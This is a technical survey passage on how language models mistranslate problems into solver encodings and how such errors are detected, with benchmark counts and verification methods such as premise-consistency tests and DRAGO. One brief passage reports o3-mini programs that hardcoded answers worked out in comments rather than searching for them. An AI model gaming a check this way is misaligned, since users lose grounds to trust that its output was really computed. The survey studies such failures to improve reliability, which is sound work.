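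They then used Z3 to test the premises behind each change. The premises were unsatisfiable in 41 of the 52 wrong changes. Another 28 changes had unsatisfiable premises but happened to match the answer key. So 69 of the 378 proofs, about 18%, were vacuous. All 69 came out as "true" because the system tried to prove each claim before its negation and stopped at the first success.

Nearly all of the vacuous proofs were on ProverQA, where they made up about a third of the changed answers. None of the six wrong changes on FOLIO was vacuous. ProverQA problems have about 18 premises on average, compared with about five in FOLIO, so a mistranslation has more premises to conflict with. But ProofWriter problems have about 15, and only two of the wrong changes there were vacuous, so the wording of the premises probably matters too.

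One ProverQA case shows how small the mistake can be. One premise is that anyone who "either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults" can express themselves. In the other premises, Michelle thinks outside the box but can't express herself. In the translation, "either ... or" included both, so thinking outside the box meant Michelle could express herself, and the premises contradicted each other. Prover9 then "proved" that Michelle is creative. In ProverQA's generator, the phrase meant "one or the other but not both". On that reading, Michelle does both, the rule doesn't apply to her, and the premises imply that she is not creative. A careful human translator might also have allowed both, because the premise doesn't include "but not both", though other sentences in the same problem do.

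The same misreading appeared in 17 of the vacuous proofs. In 13 others, the original premises were consistent, but a step in the language model's reasoning introduced the contradiction. Some of these steps weren't claims about the problem. For example, "Cannot conclude Charlie is nice" became a formula that is false in every situation.

These figures cover only problems that the language model had answered "uncertain". Most of the five models were lightweight versions, such as GPT-5 Nano, and stronger models may contradict themselves less often. Still, contradictory premises caused about four fifths of the wrong changes, and the system could have detected all of those contradictions without an answer key.

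### Test the premises before the claim

The remedy is to run three tests instead of one:

1. Test the premises alone. If the result is `unsat`, stop, because no conclusion drawn from them means anything.
2. Add the claim to the premises and test again.
3. Remove the claim, add its negation and test once more.

The examples in this table use the two premises about Ana, except in the last row:

| Premises alone | With the claim | With its negation | Meaning | Example |
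|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sat` | `sat` | `unsat` | The claim follows | Ana speaks first |
| `sat` | `unsat` | `sat` | The claim is refuted | Ben speaks first |
| `sat` | `sat` | `sat` | Undetermined | Cho speaks second |
| `unsat` | `unsat` | `unsat` | Inconsistent premises | Any claim, once the encoding includes `ben == 1` |

If a test that the conclusion depends on returns `unknown`, the question stays unresolved.

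No other combination of `sat` and `unsat` can occur. If some situation satisfies the premises, the claim is either true or false in it, so the second and third tests can't both return `unsat`. Two `unsat` results therefore show that the premises are inconsistent, even without the first test. But a system that stops at its first proof, as Canoğlu and Qara's did, never gets the second result. The first test also gives the user a concrete situation in which all the translated premises hold, which a "follows" verdict otherwise lacks. If that situation violates the text, the encoding is missing something.

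Ganguly and colleagues build these distinctions into Sequent-Prover, a family of language models that they trained to write Z3 programs, read the results and revise. They call a claim entailed only if the premises are satisfiable and adding the claim's negation makes them unsatisfiable. Inconsistent premises get a separate status, which takes priority over any verdict on the claim. The other statuses are contradictory, possible but not forced, and unresolved.

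In one of their examples, a FOLIO problem, an extra test corrects the answer. The claim is that Tom will rent at the Olive Garden. He will rent only if the deposit is below $1,500, but the deposit there is at least a month's rent, $2,000. Before training, the smallest model tested only the negation of the claim, got `sat`, and answered "uncertain". The trained version also tested the claim itself, got `unsat`, and correctly answered "false".

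In another problem, the claim is that an animal called Rockie is a turtle. The premises imply that Rockie is a rabbit or a squirrel, but they don't rule out that a rabbit is also a turtle. The untrained model added rules to exclude this and answered "false". The trained model also added such rules at one point, but then found that both the claim and its negation were unsatisfiable. It tested the premises alone, got `unsat` again, and removed the rules it had invented. Without them, the tests of the claim and its negation both returned `sat`, and the model gave the expected answer, "uncertain".

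Premises can be inconsistent because the original text contradicts itself, not only because the translation is bad. This happened in a problem with twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people, and the trained model correctly answered that the premises contradicted each other. The first test, like any `unsat` verdict, can't distinguish a contradictory text from a faulty encoding of a consistent one.

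Training raised the smallest model's accuracy from 85.6% to 97.0% across 37 benchmarks. On ProofWriter, the share of problems it got right on all four attempts rose from 7.4% to 92.6%, although the test included only 54 problems. The training taught many skills at once, including the grammar of the solver's language, so these gains don't measure the value of the consistency test. Ganguly and colleagues also count correct answers that come with an `unsat` result, but they don't require the premises to be consistent, so the count can't show how many of the proofs were vacuous.

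Vaccarino and colleagues' repair system also tests whether the premises are consistent. A theorem prover needs a different test because it looks for proofs rather than satisfying assignments. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) describes replacing the conclusion with "False" and trying to prove that. If the prover succeeds, the premises contradict each other, and a language model revises them. A failed attempt is weaker evidence of consistency than `sat`, because there may be a proof that the prover didn't find.

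*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a variant for finished proofs. A program replaces the theorem's goal with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the same proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the goal, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory. A formal statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals, a pair of functions used in optics, prompted this check. The statement had seemed faithful when its back-translation was compared with the original, but a later review of the proof showed that two of the statement's assumptions could not both hold.

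Refusing to answer from inconsistent premises can lower measured accuracy. Canoğlu and Qara calculate that on ProverQA it would have raised the share of correct changes from 78.4% to 96.4% but lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 points, because 27 vacuous proofs had matched the answer key. A user who wants a checkable answer doesn't need those proofs, since premises that prove a claim and its opposite equally well support neither.

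### Mistranslations that pass all three tests

Premises can be consistent and still wrong. If `cho == ana + 1` replaces `ana < cho`, the premises are satisfiable. They remain satisfiable when "Cho speaks second" is added, and become unsatisfiable when its negation is added instead. The table therefore classifies the claim as following, although the text leaves it open. The first test detects an invented premise only if that premise conflicts with another.

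Canoğlu and Qara attribute ten of their system's other wrong changes, including all six on FOLIO, to translations of this kind. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that in legal reasoning, language models added premises with no basis in the source text, such as assumptions about harm. Vaccarino and colleagues examined 1,088 wrong answers from two Claude models on FOLIO and ProverQA. In 957 of them (88%), the encoding ran without errors but produced the wrong label.

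The tests also depend on the translation of the claim and its negation. Suppose the only premise is that Ana speaks before Ben, the claim is "Ana speaks first", and the language model writes the negation as "Ana speaks last". Ana can't speak last if Ben speaks after her, so the solver returns `unsat` and the claim appears to follow. The correct negation is "Ana does not speak first". The order Cho, Ana, Ben satisfies both this negation and the premise, so it is a countermodel to the claim. A program can avoid this particular mistake by having the language model translate only the claim and then negating the formula itself, as in `Not(ana == 1)`.

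## How often does each kind of failure occur?

The ratio of wrong solutions to verdicts of no solution varies by task. In a 2023 test, wrong solutions outnumbered `unsat` verdicts by almost nine to one on problems about systems of equations. On problems about family relationships, the same system returned twice as many `unsat` verdicts as wrong solutions. Most later counts use broader categories, whose definitions vary between studies.

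### Where each count puts a wrong `unsat`

A wrong `unsat` verdict is hard to classify as silent or visible, because the solver reports no error but the user gets no answer. Amonkar, Le Bras and Zhang (2025), in *Natural Language Planning via Coding and Inference Scaling*, the first version of the planning study discussed earlier, had a separate category for it, "no plan". Others grouped it with crashes, or with wrong answers:

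| Source | Outcomes | Where a wrong `unsat` goes | Silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Correct, wrong, error, unsatisfiable, several solutions | Its own category, treated as declining to answer | No |
| Amonkar and colleagues | Correct plan, wrong plan, no plan, error | "No plan" | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Correct, wrong, no valid output | With crashes and timeouts | No |
| *Know Your Limits* | Correct, wrong, invalid | Contradictory premises are "invalid", like code that doesn't run | No |
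| Vaccarino and colleagues | Correct, wrong but runnable, not runnable | With the runnable failures | Yes |

Vaccarino and colleagues define silent outcomes as everything except compilation errors, crashes, timeouts and exhausted resources, so a clean `unsat` counts as silent. They report that most failures are silent, but that total can include verdicts that would count as visible in the other four studies. The label "UNSAT" can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues use it for a returned solution that fails their check, which is nearly the opposite of a solver's `unsat`.

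### Equations and family relationships

Only Ye and colleagues report all the relevant outcomes separately. Their figures are dated because they come from code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for writing code. They tested it on three datasets. GSM is a set of grade-school math word problems, and GSM-SYS is the part of GSM whose human-written solutions use systems of equations. CLUTRR consists of short stories from which the reader has to work out how two people are related.

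| Outcome (% of problems) | GSM | GSM-SYS | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 71.8 | 69.4 | 68.3 |
| Wrong answer | 21.2 | 20.6 | 7.7 |
| Unsatisfiable | 1.5 | 2.4 | 15.5 |
| Several solutions | 3.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Error or timeout | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The system failed on about 30% of the problems in each set. On GSM-SYS, two thirds of those failures were wrong answers. On CLUTRR, a quarter were wrong answers and about half were `unsat` verdicts.

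A system's *coverage* is the share of problems it answers, and its *selective accuracy* is the share of those answers that are correct. A contradiction lowers coverage, while a wrong answer lowers selective accuracy. This difference matters to a user who can't check the answers. On GSM-SYS, the system had 90% coverage and 77% selective accuracy. On CLUTRR, its coverage was only 76%, but its selective accuracy was 90%.

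The table has a "several solutions" row because Ye and colleagues accepted an answer only if it held in every solution. A system that stopped at the first solution it found would have answered those problems too, some of them wrongly, so its rate of wrong answers could have been up to five percentage points higher on GSM-SYS and CLUTRR.

### Planning, before and after revision

Amonkar and colleagues used NaturalPlan, a benchmark with three tasks: finding a meeting time, planning a trip between cities with limited flights, and arranging to meet friends around a city. The meeting-time problems state that a solution exists, so a program that finds none has failed.

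The first version of the study allowed no revisions. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, made few syntax errors when it wrote ordinary Python but many when it wrote for Z3. Amonkar and colleagues attribute this to a lack of Z3 code in the training data. The models could reliably define and call the solver, and almost all the "no plan" and "wrong plan" results came from missing or wrong constraints. Whether the solver returned no plan or a wrong plan depended on how the faulty constraint combined with the others.

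The August 2026 version added the revisions described earlier, which removed most of the errors and "no plan" results but not the wrong plans. Amonkar and colleagues also annotated 80 cases by hand and found that the main problem was wrongly stated constraints, which accounted for 95% of the cases for Qwen3.

Revision stopped as soon as a program returned any plan, so replacing a contradiction with a wrong plan would also have reduced the number of "no plan" results, much as in the four-point coloring example. A fall in "no plan" results is therefore an improvement only to the extent that the number of correct plans rises.

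A program can produce a correct plan without searching for one. In the first version, Amonkar and colleagues inspected ten Python programs from OpenAI's o3-mini that had produced correct trip plans. In two of them, the model had worked out the itinerary in the comments, and the program only printed the finished text.

### Failures that run without an error

Vaccarino and colleagues counted failures in Claude Haiku 4.5's and Claude Sonnet 4.6's first attempts to encode three kinds of problem. The logic problems came from FOLIO and ProverQA. The constraint problems came from Text2Zinc and CP-Bench, and the models encoded them in MiniZinc, a language for describing such problems. The planning problems came from Planetarium, where the task is to write a formal description of a starting state and a goal.

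| Task | Attempts | Failures | Did not run | Ran without an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 5,020 | 1,088 | 131 | 957 (88%) |
| Constraint programming | 346 | 220 | 134 | 86 (39%) |
| Planning | 600 | 187 | 0 | 187 (100%) |

Across all three tasks, 82% of the failures ran without an error. That average mostly reflects the logic task, which contributed 5,020 of the 5,966 attempts because the models translated the same 702 problems several times.

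A failure that "ran" also means something different in each row. In logic, it is a wrong label, and a contradiction among the premises can make the solver return "true". In planning, it is a faulty description, since Vaccarino and colleagues compared the model's description with a reference and didn't score the plan itself. Some of the 187 faulty descriptions might have led a planner to a wrong plan and others to no plan.

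The figure for constraint programming is probably too low. For optimization problems, Vaccarino and colleagues compared the solution's value with a reference value. But 55 of the 173 constraint problems only ask for a valid solution, and for those they checked whether the solver found a solution and reported it in the required format. A solution that broke a condition in the text could therefore pass as correct, so satisfiable-but-wrong answers to those problems can easily be left out of the count, although missing answers can still be included.

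An experiment in the same paper measured how much error messages can help. One version of the repair system revised only encodings that failed to parse, execute or solve. This raised accuracy on constraint programming by an average of 10.7 percentage points across four models, but made almost no difference in logic and planning. On ProverQA, for example, Sonnet 4.6 scored 77.2% without repair and 77.0% with it.

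This fits the failure counts, since nearly all the faulty encodings in logic and planning ran. Lenient scoring might have inflated the gain in constraint programming, because a repaired program could pass by returning any solution, but it can't explain most of the gain. The gain was about as large on Text2Zinc, where only 10 of the 110 problems are scored that way. Vaccarino and colleagues' full system, which also looks for faults in encodings that run, added another 11.3 points.

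*Know Your Limits* reports comparable figures for legal reasoning with an SMT solver. Five models had three chances to fix code that failed. After that, 28.7% of Llama's responses and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were still invalid because the code didn't work or the premises contradicted each other. None of Claude's responses were invalid, but 25.5% of its classifications were wrong, so all of its remaining errors were silent. This count doesn't treat contradictory premises as silent errors.

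### Missing answers in constraint programming

Wang and colleagues' test of 100 combinatorial problems provides a much larger count for constraint programming. Each program had to solve many versions of its problem, with up to 256 seconds for each version and 4,577 versions across all the problems. Before these timed runs, the models could revise a program up to four times if it crashed, ran too slowly or returned output in the wrong format.

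The models wrote either Python code for the solver in Google's OR-Tools or a MiniZinc description for the same solver. Subtracting the published shares gives these outcomes:

| Model | Language | No valid output | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Python | 21.4% | 8.4% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | MiniZinc | 43.5% | 4.3% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Python | 18.4% | 10.0% | 71.6% |
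| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniZinc | 41.2% | 4.4% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Python | 47.7% | 8.4% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiniZinc | 66.2% | 3.8% | 30.0% |

Missing answers outnumber wrong ones in every row, but many of the missing answers may not come from mistranslation. "No valid output" includes crashes, timeouts and badly formatted results as well as `unsat` verdicts, and even a faithful encoding can take more than 256 seconds on a hard problem. "Wrong" includes valid but suboptimal solutions, because 42 of the 100 problems ask for an optimum. The 4,577 results also aren't independent. Each program handled every version of its problem, typically about 60, so one mistranslation could produce dozens of wrong answers.

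The mix of failures changed with the programming language, even though the problems and the solver were the same. With MiniZinc, all three models returned fewer solutions, and a slightly larger share of those solutions was correct. When Wang and colleagues changed the prompt to also ask for an efficient program, DeepSeek's wrong answers in Python with OR-Tools roughly doubled, from 8.4% to 17.3%, while its missing answers barely changed. The results of the two stronger models changed little.

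*CP-SynC* (Song and Cohen, 2026) sorts errors in MiniZinc encodings by the check that caught them. Syntax errors were the most common and formatting errors the least common, with errors in the solver's status and in the encoding's meaning (semantic errors) in between. Gemini had the most syntax errors but few errors caught by later checks, probably because it used up its repair attempts before its encodings reached those checks. A low count of semantic errors can therefore mean that few encodings reached the semantic check.

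This effect should weaken as models improve. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) covers the related task of writing annotations for a program verifier. Syntax errors affected 27% of GPT-4's attempts but only 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's. If solver encodings improve in the same way, most future failures will be wrong solutions and clean `unsat` verdicts.

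### When does a mistake become a contradiction?

The type of mistake explains part of the variation. A solvable problem becomes unsatisfiable only if a constraint is added or altered, and the solver returns an invalid solution only if a constraint is missing or altered.

Omissions are common in optimization. Typical errors in *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of large optimization problems, include leaving out capacity limits and the rule that what flows into a point must flow out. Misstated constraints were the largest category of error for Claude Opus 4.6, at 39.1%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, the largest category was programming mistakes, such as undefined variables, at 34.6% and 32.0%.

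An altered constraint can lead to either a wrong solution or a verdict of no solution. A mistake probably causes a contradiction more often when the constraints interlock tightly, and a wrong solution more often when they are loose. This is an inference, since none of these studies varied the tightness of the constraints while keeping everything else the same.

The speaker puzzle suggests a refinement. Its two clues allow only one order, so the puzzle is as tight as possible. Yet reversing either clue produces another order, not a contradiction. Now suppose the text also says that Ana speaks first. This clue is redundant, because the other two already imply it. But with the extra clue in the encoding, reversing either of the original clues makes the encoding unsatisfiable:

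| Clue reversed | Without the extra clue | With "Ana speaks first" |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana speaks before Ben" | Ben, Ana, Cho | No solution |
| "Cho speaks immediately after Ana" | Cho, Ana, Ben | No solution |

So redundancy seems to matter more than tightness. A mistake produces a contradiction when other constraints already settle what the faulty one gets wrong.

The figures from Ye and colleagues fit this explanation better than the simpler one. A system of equations can have just enough equations to determine its answer. If x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, then x is 2. Misreading the 1 as a 3 gives x = 3, which is wrong, but the equations are still consistent. Family relationships constrain each other more. Nobody can be one person's son and another person's sister, so if the encoding includes such rules, a misread relationship can contradict them and leave the problem with no solution.

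Wrong answers and `unsat` verdicts together made up 22.7% of the results on GSM, 23.0% on GSM-SYS and 23.2% on CLUTRR, but the split between the two was very different. The model seems to have made consequential mistakes about equally often on all three sets, with the structure of the problems determining whether a mistake led to a wrong answer or an `unsat` verdict. But the evidence is limited to three sets and one old model, and the similar totals could be a coincidence.

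In trip planning, redundant information can expose an encoding mistake. In one NaturalPlan problem, a seven-day trip includes four days in Madrid, three in Dublin and two in Tallinn. These add up to nine because each of the two travel days counts for both cities. An encoding that counts each travel day only once needs nine days for a seven-day trip, so it has no solution. In the task of meeting friends, if the encoding ends a time window an hour too late, the solver can usually still return a plan, but the traveler may then arrive after the friend has left.

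The other counts can't settle the question. Missing answers are common in Wang and colleagues' combinatorial problems, as the inference predicts, but that category combines contradictions with crashes and timeouts. Vaccarino and colleagues count `unsat` verdicts and wrong solutions together. The logic results discussed earlier are mixed, since long lists of premises often led to contradictions in ProverQA but rarely in ProofWriter.

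### Errors in the benchmarks

Every count also depends on an answer key, and answer keys contain translation errors. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers trained in logic checked by hand 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, a set of sentences and formulas generated by GPT-4. They cross-checked each other's work and found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS entries. Before discussion, they disagreed about whether a formula was correct in 9.1% of the FOLIO cases and 7% of the MALLS cases.

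The faults in the keys resemble those in the models' encodings. Of the 117 faulty FOLIO entries, 88 (three quarters) were grammatical but misstated the meaning, so they would have produced no syntax error. The reviewers found no wrong formulas among the 213 entries in a third set, which consisted of students' answers to logic exercises that an automatic tool had already checked.

Errors in the reference formulas matter most in studies that compare a model's formula with the reference. When Brunello and colleagues scored Gemma 4 31B against corrected FOLIO formulas, its accuracy rose from 50.9% to 74.2%. About half of its apparent failures had come from errors in the reference formulas or the vocabulary supplied with them. In addition, 17.8% of FOLIO entries contain a sentence with more than one defensible translation, but the reference formulas allow only one.

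Studies that score only the final answer depend on the labels "true", "false" and "uncertain". Brunello and colleagues corrected 8.4% of the labels in FOLIO. That is a large share when a good system gets about 85% of the answers right, because a correct answer to a mislabeled problem looks like a silent failure. Vaccarino and colleagues used the corrected labels, but the 2023 systems predate them.

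*Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (Ni, Xiao and Liang, 2026) also repaired FOLIO, but with language models. When a solver's result conflicted with the label, the models revised the formulas until the solver reproduced the label. This works if the label is right, but if it is wrong, the models could replace a correct formula with one that produces the wrong label.

The most damaging defect is in Planetarium. Its "floor-tile" problems describe robots that paint a grid of tiles, and a program generates each description from a formal reference. Vaccarino and colleagues found two bugs in the program. One replaced the robot's position with the robot's name, as in "The robot is at tile robot1." The other reversed the spatial relations between tiles. Both bugs affect 3,086 of the 6,172 floor-tile problems in the test set, or half. A model that translates one of these texts faithfully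 gets no credit, because the text contradicts the reference.

Vaccarino and colleagues' sample of 300 planning problems included 58 of these, and neither Claude model solved any of them. After the researchers repaired the texts, Haiku 4.5 solved 52 and Sonnet 4.6 solved 49. The defect therefore accounts for 116 of the 187 planning failures they counted, including 58 of Sonnet 4.6's 61. All 71 failures on the other 242 problems ran without an error, and 68 of them came from Haiku 4.5.

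## How can an answer be checked against the problem text without an answer key?

A witness is easy to check only if a person or program reads the problem text again. Benchmarks avoid this second reading by using an *answer key*, which holds the correct answers or a reference encoding. A user with a new problem has only the text, the encoding and the solver's result.

The second reading helps only if it doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first. In the speaker puzzle, Cho speaks immediately after Ana. Suppose the language model reverses this clue and writes `ana == cho + 1`, so the solver returns Cho, Ana, Ben. If the same model then writes a program to check the order and reverses the clue again, the program will accept the wrong order.

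A second reading catches fewer errors when a clue's wording causes the mistake than when the mistake is random. Suppose a model misreads a certain kind of clue one time in ten. If its mistakes are random, both readings will be wrong about one time in a hundred. If it misreads the same clues every time because of their wording, both readings will be wrong one time in ten, and the check won't catch any of these errors.

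### People and hand-written checkers

A person can compare the order with the clues one at a time, without looking at the encoding. They are unlikely to make the same mistake as the language model, unless the text is ambiguous and both choose the same wrong reading. Whoever wrote the problem is less likely to misread it, because they know what they meant.

However, somebody has to do this for every answer. Comparing one order with two clues takes seconds, but a monthly roster for fifty nurses can involve thousands of comparisons. Checking the encoding instead requires someone who can read the formal language, and even trained readers don't always agree. The two reviewers who corrected FOLIO's formulas initially disagreed about 9.1% of them.

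If the same type of problem comes up often, a programmer can write a checker once and reuse it. The benchmark behind *CP-SynC* shows the work involved. For each of its 100 problems, Song and Cohen prepared a vetted encoding, a fixed format for answers, and a function that converts an answer into values for the encoding's variables. To check an answer, they add those values to the vetted encoding and run the solver. A result of `sat` means the answer meets every constraint. For optimization problems, they run a second query to check whether any solution is strictly better.

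They also had to remove constraints that weren't in the problem text, such as those that speed up the search by ruling out mirror images of the same solution. A checker with these constraints will reject valid answers.

A hand-written checker doesn't inherit mistakes from the language model's encoding, but it still needs the details of each new case, such as which nurses are on leave. If a language model extracts those details from an email, the checker inherits any mistakes the model makes. For a one-off problem, a vetted encoding makes little sense as a checker, because the user could solve the problem with it directly.

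### Checkers written by a language model

A language model can write a new checker for each problem. In the default setup of *CP-SynC*, three copies of a model write encodings, and three others write checkers in Python from the problem text. These three don't see the encodings, so they can't copy a mistake from the encodings. A checker tests one requirement after another and reports what it finds, such as two queens on a chessboard sharing a column.

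If most of the checkers reject a solution, the model that wrote the encoding receives their objections and their code. It can then revise the encoding or decide that the checkers are wrong. Three more copies of the model compare the remaining encodings and vote on which one to use.

Song and Cohen found that such checkers wrongly reject correct solutions at rates from 14.7% for those written by Claude Sonnet 4 to 26% for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The models did much worse when asked to review the benchmark's correct encodings. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly rejected 28.3% of them, Qwen3-Next 73%, and Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote the best checkers, 46.3%. Testing one concrete answer is probably easier than judging a whole encoding.

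They didn't measure how often the checkers accept a wrong solution, as happens with the reversed clue. That is the more serious error for a user who wants to rely on the result. Three checkers from one model also aren't independent of each other. *CP-SynC* varies the wording of the problem or the randomness of the output between copies, which helps more with random mistakes than with systematic ones.

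False rejections cause trouble too, because the model may "correct" a good encoding to satisfy a bad checker. Song and Cohen tested this by switching parts of the system on and off:

| Setup | Qwen3-Next, % correct | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Several encodings, most common answer | 78.0 | 64.3 |
| With checkers | 77.7 | 63.7 |
| With a model choosing among the encodings | 78.7 | 65.0 |
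| With both | 82.3 | 67.0 |

The checkers helped only when another copy of the model could read their code and ignore the bad checkers. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones probably write better checkers. But no checker of this kind can help with a verdict of no solution, because it needs a solution to test. *CP-SynC* treats every `unsat` as an error in the encoding, as Amonkar and colleagues did.

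### Asking a model to review the encoding

Asking the model what is wrong with its own encoding takes less effort. Vaccarino and colleagues tested this with newer models. Whenever an encoding ran without an error, they asked the model to list any mistakes in one call and to rewrite the encoding accordingly in a second.

On FOLIO and ProverQA, the two Claude models flagged every wrong encoding as faulty, but they also flagged 90.6% of the correct ones. Because 3,932 of the 5,020 encodings were correct, only about 23% of the flagged ones were wrong, which makes a flag very weak evidence of an error.

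Acting on self-review also broke more encodings than it fixed. Across all the benchmarks and models, it broke 1,006 of 8,559 correct encodings, or 11.8%. On planning problems, it lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 79.7% to 70.3%.

Self-review did better in constraint programming, where it raised accuracy by about 13 points on average. But this baseline also used the solver's error messages to repair encodings that had failed to run, and those repairs alone raised accuracy almost as much.

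### Testing each constraint on small cases

Instead of asking for an opinion, a system can ask the model for examples and let the solver compare them with the encoding. Raza and Milic-Frayling, in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025), call this *semantic self-verification*. They compare it to the way school students test an equation on a few numbers to see whether it makes sense. It works as follows:

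1. The model writes an encoding in separate blocks, one per constraint, each with a comment that restates the constraint in plain language.
2. For each comment, the model describes one concrete case that satisfies the constraint and one that violates it, and translates both for the solver.
3. The solver tests each constraint against its own two cases. It should return `sat` for the first and `unsat` for the second.
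4. The system also checks that the encoding gives exactly one answer and that no constraint is trivially true.
5. If everything passes, the system labels the answer as verified. Otherwise it tries to repair the encoding or generates a new one. If nothing passes, the user gets an answer labeled as unverified.

In one example, a law-school question about repair technicians, Stacy doesn't repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A faulty encoding requires only that there be at least one type they don't both repair. The model's second test case has both of them repairing televisions, which the text forbids. The solver returns `sat` because the two could still differ on radios, so the test exposes the mistake.

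The same method would catch the reversed clue in the speaker puzzle. The table shows what the solver returns for three cases when it has only the slot limits, the one-speaker-per-slot rule and one version of the clue "Cho speaks immediately after Ana":

| Case | Expected | `cho == ana + 1` (correct) | `ana == cho + 1` (reversed) | `ana < cho` (too weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana 1, Cho 2 | `sat` | `sat` | **`unsat`** | `sat` |
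| Cho 1, Ana 2 | `unsat` | `unsat` | **`sat`** | `unsat` |
| Ana 1, Cho 3 | `unsat` | `unsat` | `unsat` | **`sat`** |

The first case alone catches the reversed clue. The weakened version in the last column is harder to catch because it fails only the third case. With only one case that satisfies the clue and one that violates it, whether the check catches the weakened version depends on which violation the model generates.

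The method assumes that a model can give an example of a rule more reliably than it can write the general formula. This has some support in a sample of failed verifications that Raza and Milic-Frayling examined. The encoding alone was wrong in 53.3% of them, the example alone in 10%, and both in 23.3%. The rest had structural faults.

With GPT-4, the results on five sets of reasoning problems were:

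| Problem set | Accuracy on all problems | Share verified | Accuracy on verified problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school questions (AR-LSAT) | 71.3% | 21.7% | 94.0% |
| FOLIO | 80.9% | 25.0% | 98.0% |
| LogicalDeduction | 89.7% | 43.7% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 100% | 66.0% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 98.0% | 75.2% | 98.7% |

The last two columns show the coverage and selective accuracy of a system that gives only its verified answers. Raza and Milic-Frayling traced every apparent error in the last column to a wrong label in the benchmark, so all the verified answers were right once the labels were corrected. For the law-school questions, they confirmed the labeling errors against the published test answers.

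That is a strong result, but the sample is small. The 21.7% of law-school questions amounts to 50 answers, and although all 50 were correct, the true error rate could still be almost 6%. A user would also have to check the remaining 78.3% of the questions some other way. Generating more encodings at different levels of randomness more than doubled coverage on the law-school questions, from 10.9%. Coverage also depends on the model. The older GPT-3.5 verified no answers on two of the five sets and at most 16.2% on the others, though about 95% or more of the answers it verified were correct.

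Five wrong answers from GPT-3.5 passed the tests. In two, the test cases didn't cover the mistake. One of these encodings used a single property for both "nice" and "kind", and no test case described someone nice but not kind. Two others contained invented constraints. In the fifth, the model got a three-word sentence stating that Fiona was quiet wrong in the same way twice, making her not quiet in both the encoding and the test case.

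This method has difficulty catching invented and missing constraints because the model derives the test cases from its own comments in the encoding. An invented constraint has its own comment and passes the cases derived from that comment. If the model leaves out "Ana speaks before Ben", there is no comment from which to derive test cases. Requiring a single answer may still catch the omission, since two orders now fit.

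### Fixed rules in place of a reviewer

Vaccarino and colleagues took the diagnosis away from the language model. In their system, DRAGO, the model still writes and revises the encodings, but an ordinary program decides what needs revising and whether to keep the result. It makes three classes of check:

- *Contract checks* look at whether the encoding has the required form. In logic, for example, it may use only the predicates in a given vocabulary, each with the right number of arguments.
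- *Solver probes* run extra queries. They test whether the premises are consistent, whether each goal in a planning problem is reachable, and which block of constraints makes an encoding unsatisfiable.
- *Specification-alignment checks* compare the encoding with details that fixed rules can extract from the text. If a planning problem mentions five balls, its encoding should declare five balls.

Only the third class of checks uses the problem text again, and it uses very little of it. These checks are therefore unlikely to repeat the model's misreadings, but they also can't detect most of them. These rules don't cover the meaning of "immediately after". The reversed clue would probably pass because the encoding has three speakers, the right names and a solution.

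When the checks find a serious fault, the model receives a description of it and proposes a rewrite. DRAGO keeps the rewrite only if it meets three conditions:

1. It runs and still uses the required vocabulary and output format.
2. The total weight of serious faults is strictly lower than before.
3. It doesn't achieve this by weakening the problem, for example by dropping a goal, or by turning a solvable encoding into an unsolvable one.

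Because the total has to fall each time, the system can't go back and forth between two versions. In logic, if the rewrite changes the answer from "uncertain" to "true" or "false", the model usually also has to translate the problem again from scratch, and the new translation has to give the same answer.

Vaccarino and colleagues tested DRAGO on five benchmarks with four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-Coder 30B and Gemma 4 31B. On average, accuracy was 12.9 points higher than without repair and 8.7 points higher than with self-review. DRAGO had the best result in 19 of the 20 combinations. For Sonnet 4.6, the percentages were:

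| Benchmark | No repair | Self-review | DRAGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (logic) | 85.0 | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| ProverQA (logic) | 77.2 | 74.1 | 90.3 |
| Text2Zinc (constraints) | 40.4 | 52.0 | 57.1 |
| CP-Bench (constraints) | 61.6 | 69.8 | 79.7 |
| Planetarium (planning) | 79.7 | 70.3 | 80.3 |

The planning score could hardly have improved, because the defective problem texts described earlier limit it to 80.7%.

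The large gain on ProverQA may come partly from one rule about wording. DRAGO reads "either ... or" to mean that the two options can't both be true, unless the text adds "or both". ProverQA's generator uses the phrase the same way, and misreading it caused many of the contradictions that Canoğlu and Qara found. Vaccarino and colleagues developed their rules without any ProverQA problems, so they didn't fit the rule to the test. But the rule could introduce a mistake if a text's author meant to allow both.

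DRAGO broke only 110 of 8,528 correct encodings (1.3%), compared with 11.8% for self-review, even though its checks often raise false alarms. On the logic problems, they flagged 95.3% of the wrong encodings and 42.6% of the correct ones. Many of these false alarms probably come from counting an undetermined claim as a fault, since "uncertain" is the right answer to more than a third of the questions.

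The rule for accepting rewrites rejected 94.6% of those that would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Without the rule, Haiku 4.5 scored 77.0% on ProverQA, about the same as with no repair. With it, the score was 89.4%. However, adding the rule to self-review raised accuracy by only 1.1 points on average, so filtering rewrites can't make up for diagnosing errors poorly.

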